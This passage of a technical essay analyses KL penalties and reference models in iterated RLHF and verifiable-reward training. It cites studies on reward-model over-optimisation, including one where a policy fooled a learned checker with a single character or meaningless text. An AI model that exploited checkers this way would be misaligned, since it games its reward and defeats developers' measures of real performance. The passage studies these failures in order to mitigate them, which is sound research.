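Some developers repeatedly collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model and train the policy further. If they keep the comparisons from k rounds, with equal numbers from each, the responses follow the average of the k policies' distributions, so each of those policies has importance weights of at most k relative to the data. After four rounds, for example, no weight exceeds 4, so the coverage argument supports using either the original model or the latest policy sampled for comparisons as the reference. If developers keep only the newest comparisons, the argument supports using only the policy that generated the compared responses.

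Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared ways of running RLHF over four rounds. They used a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the labels. The most robust procedure was to pool the comparisons from all rounds and restart each round from the instruction-tuned model. Over-optimization shrank from round to round but did not disappear, and the gains levelled off after about three rounds.

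Starting each round from the previous round's policy did worst, because that policy had already over-optimized its reward model and later training with better reward models did not correct this. Its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round partway between the previous round's initial model and its final policy led to steady improvement, except in the runs that had over-optimized most.

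Pooling helped partly because it provided more data. When Wolf and colleagues sampled from all rounds but kept the total number of comparisons constant, the result was only slightly better than with the newest comparisons alone. If pooling helped mainly by covering the earlier policies, this sample should have kept more of the benefit.

The best procedure resembles Haddouche and Sakhi's bandit method, which keeps its prior at the first policy while later policies supply data. But Ackermann and colleagues got better results by continuing from the latest policy and moving the reference there. The strength of the penalty may explain the difference. Wolf and colleagues used a β of 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats lowered the objective by only 0.02 points of reward, while Ackermann and colleagues used 0.05. The reward scales may differ, but a policy that has stayed close to reliable data is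 safer to restart from than one that has already exploited its reward model. Because their penalty was so weak, Wolf and colleagues' results also depend more on the starting model than on the reference.

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) shows how much the source of new scores matters. When a strong judge scored new responses directly, a 70-billion-parameter model improved in each of three rounds. In another experiment, a reward model trained only on the existing comparisons replaced the judge, and the policy barely improved on the instruction-tuned model. The reward model's score kept rising while the judge's score fell.

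### Rewards checked by a program

In mathematics and programming, a program can check each new response, so developers need no reward model or comparisons. If the program is correct, it checks unusual responses as reliably as common ones. The limited number of prompts still causes sampling error, which the parameter KL accounts for. The bandit bounds then give no reason to stay near a reference model's output distribution.

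*DAPO* (2025), an open training system for reasoning models, omits the KL penalty as unnecessary, on the grounds that a model learning to produce long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point. It sets the reward by comparing the final answer with the correct one, partly because learned reward models are prone to reward hacking.

The penalty is still used in this field. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes it as a common addition that prevents drift, and *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* includes it in the standard objective. Its measured effects are small and mixed. In the experiments described earlier, accuracy was slightly higher without the penalty in *Self-Aligned Reward* and slightly lower without it in *ReToolSQL*.

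If the penalty is meant to preserve entropy or earlier abilities, the natural reference is a model that still has them, regardless of where the training data came from.

Checkers also make mistakes. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model them with two error rates, one for accepting wrong answers and one for rejecting correct ones. Suppose a checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones. A policy with a true accuracy of 0.6 then gets a measured accuracy of

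0.05 · 0.4 + 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.5

Developers who know the two rates can recover the true accuracy as (0.5 − 0.05)/0.75 = 0.6. Constant error rates like these weaken the training signal but don't change which policy is best. The danger is that a policy finds a kind of wrong answer that the checker accepts much more often than others.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared a rule-based checker with language-model checkers, using GPT-4o to estimate the correct rewards. The rule-based rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout training. A checker trained to verify answers failed after about 450 iterations, when the policy learned to get credit for a single character or a long string of meaningless text. Developers who use a learned checker depend on how a model judges unfamiliar responses, as they do with a reward model.

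*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that a KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction. Exploits stay rare if the divergence from the reference model and that model's own rate of exploits are both small. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and exact gradient ascent starts at the reference model, the penalized objective never falls, so the divergence cannot exceed 1/β, where β is the penalty coefficient.

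With β = 0.04, a common value, the limit is 25 nats. By the earlier formula for behaviour that is rare under the reference, this limit gives no guarantee unless the reference model exploits the checker less than about once in 140 billion responses. With β = 1, the limit is 1 nat, and an exploit that the reference model uses once in a million responses can occur in at most 12% of the policy's responses. This calculation requires only that the reference model rarely use the exploit, so it does not depend on who collected any data.

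### An assumption made for simplicity

The sample-size results for KL-penalized learning assume that the reference policy collected the data, so they do not test whether this match matters. Both Zhao and colleagues and Ji and colleagues make this assumption "for simplicity". Their methods still handle two tasks separately, using an uncertainty term to allow for scarce data and the KL penalty to keep the policy near the reference. If another policy had collected the data, the uncertainty term would still be largest where data are scarce.

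The guarantee would change, however, because it depends on the optimal policy's largest importance weight. That weight is at most exp(1/β) relative to the reference. To get the limit relative to the policy that collected the data, we multiply by the largest ratio of the reference policy's probabilities to that policy's. In the example with three kinds of response, this ratio is 9, for long answers, so with β = 0.5 the limit rises from 7.4 to about 67. Ordinary fine-tuning has no uncertainty term, so the KL penalty has to do both tasks, and it can account for coverage only if the reference resembles the policy that collected the data.

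A direct test would hold the comparisons, the reward model and the starting policy fixed and vary only the reference. One policy would be penalized for diverging from its starting model, one for diverging from a model fitted to the compared responses, and one for diverging from an unrelated model of similar quality. Researchers would tune β separately for each and judge the results with fresh human comparisons. If the penalty is useful because of coverage, the fitted model's advantage should be largest when comparisons are few and their source is far from the starting model.

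Another test requires no new training. Researchers could sample responses from many existing policies, measure the reward model's error on them, and check whether the error grows with divergence from the reference model or from the compared responses. If divergence from the reference model predicts the error equally well when other models wrote the compared responses, the coverage argument does not explain why the penalty helps.
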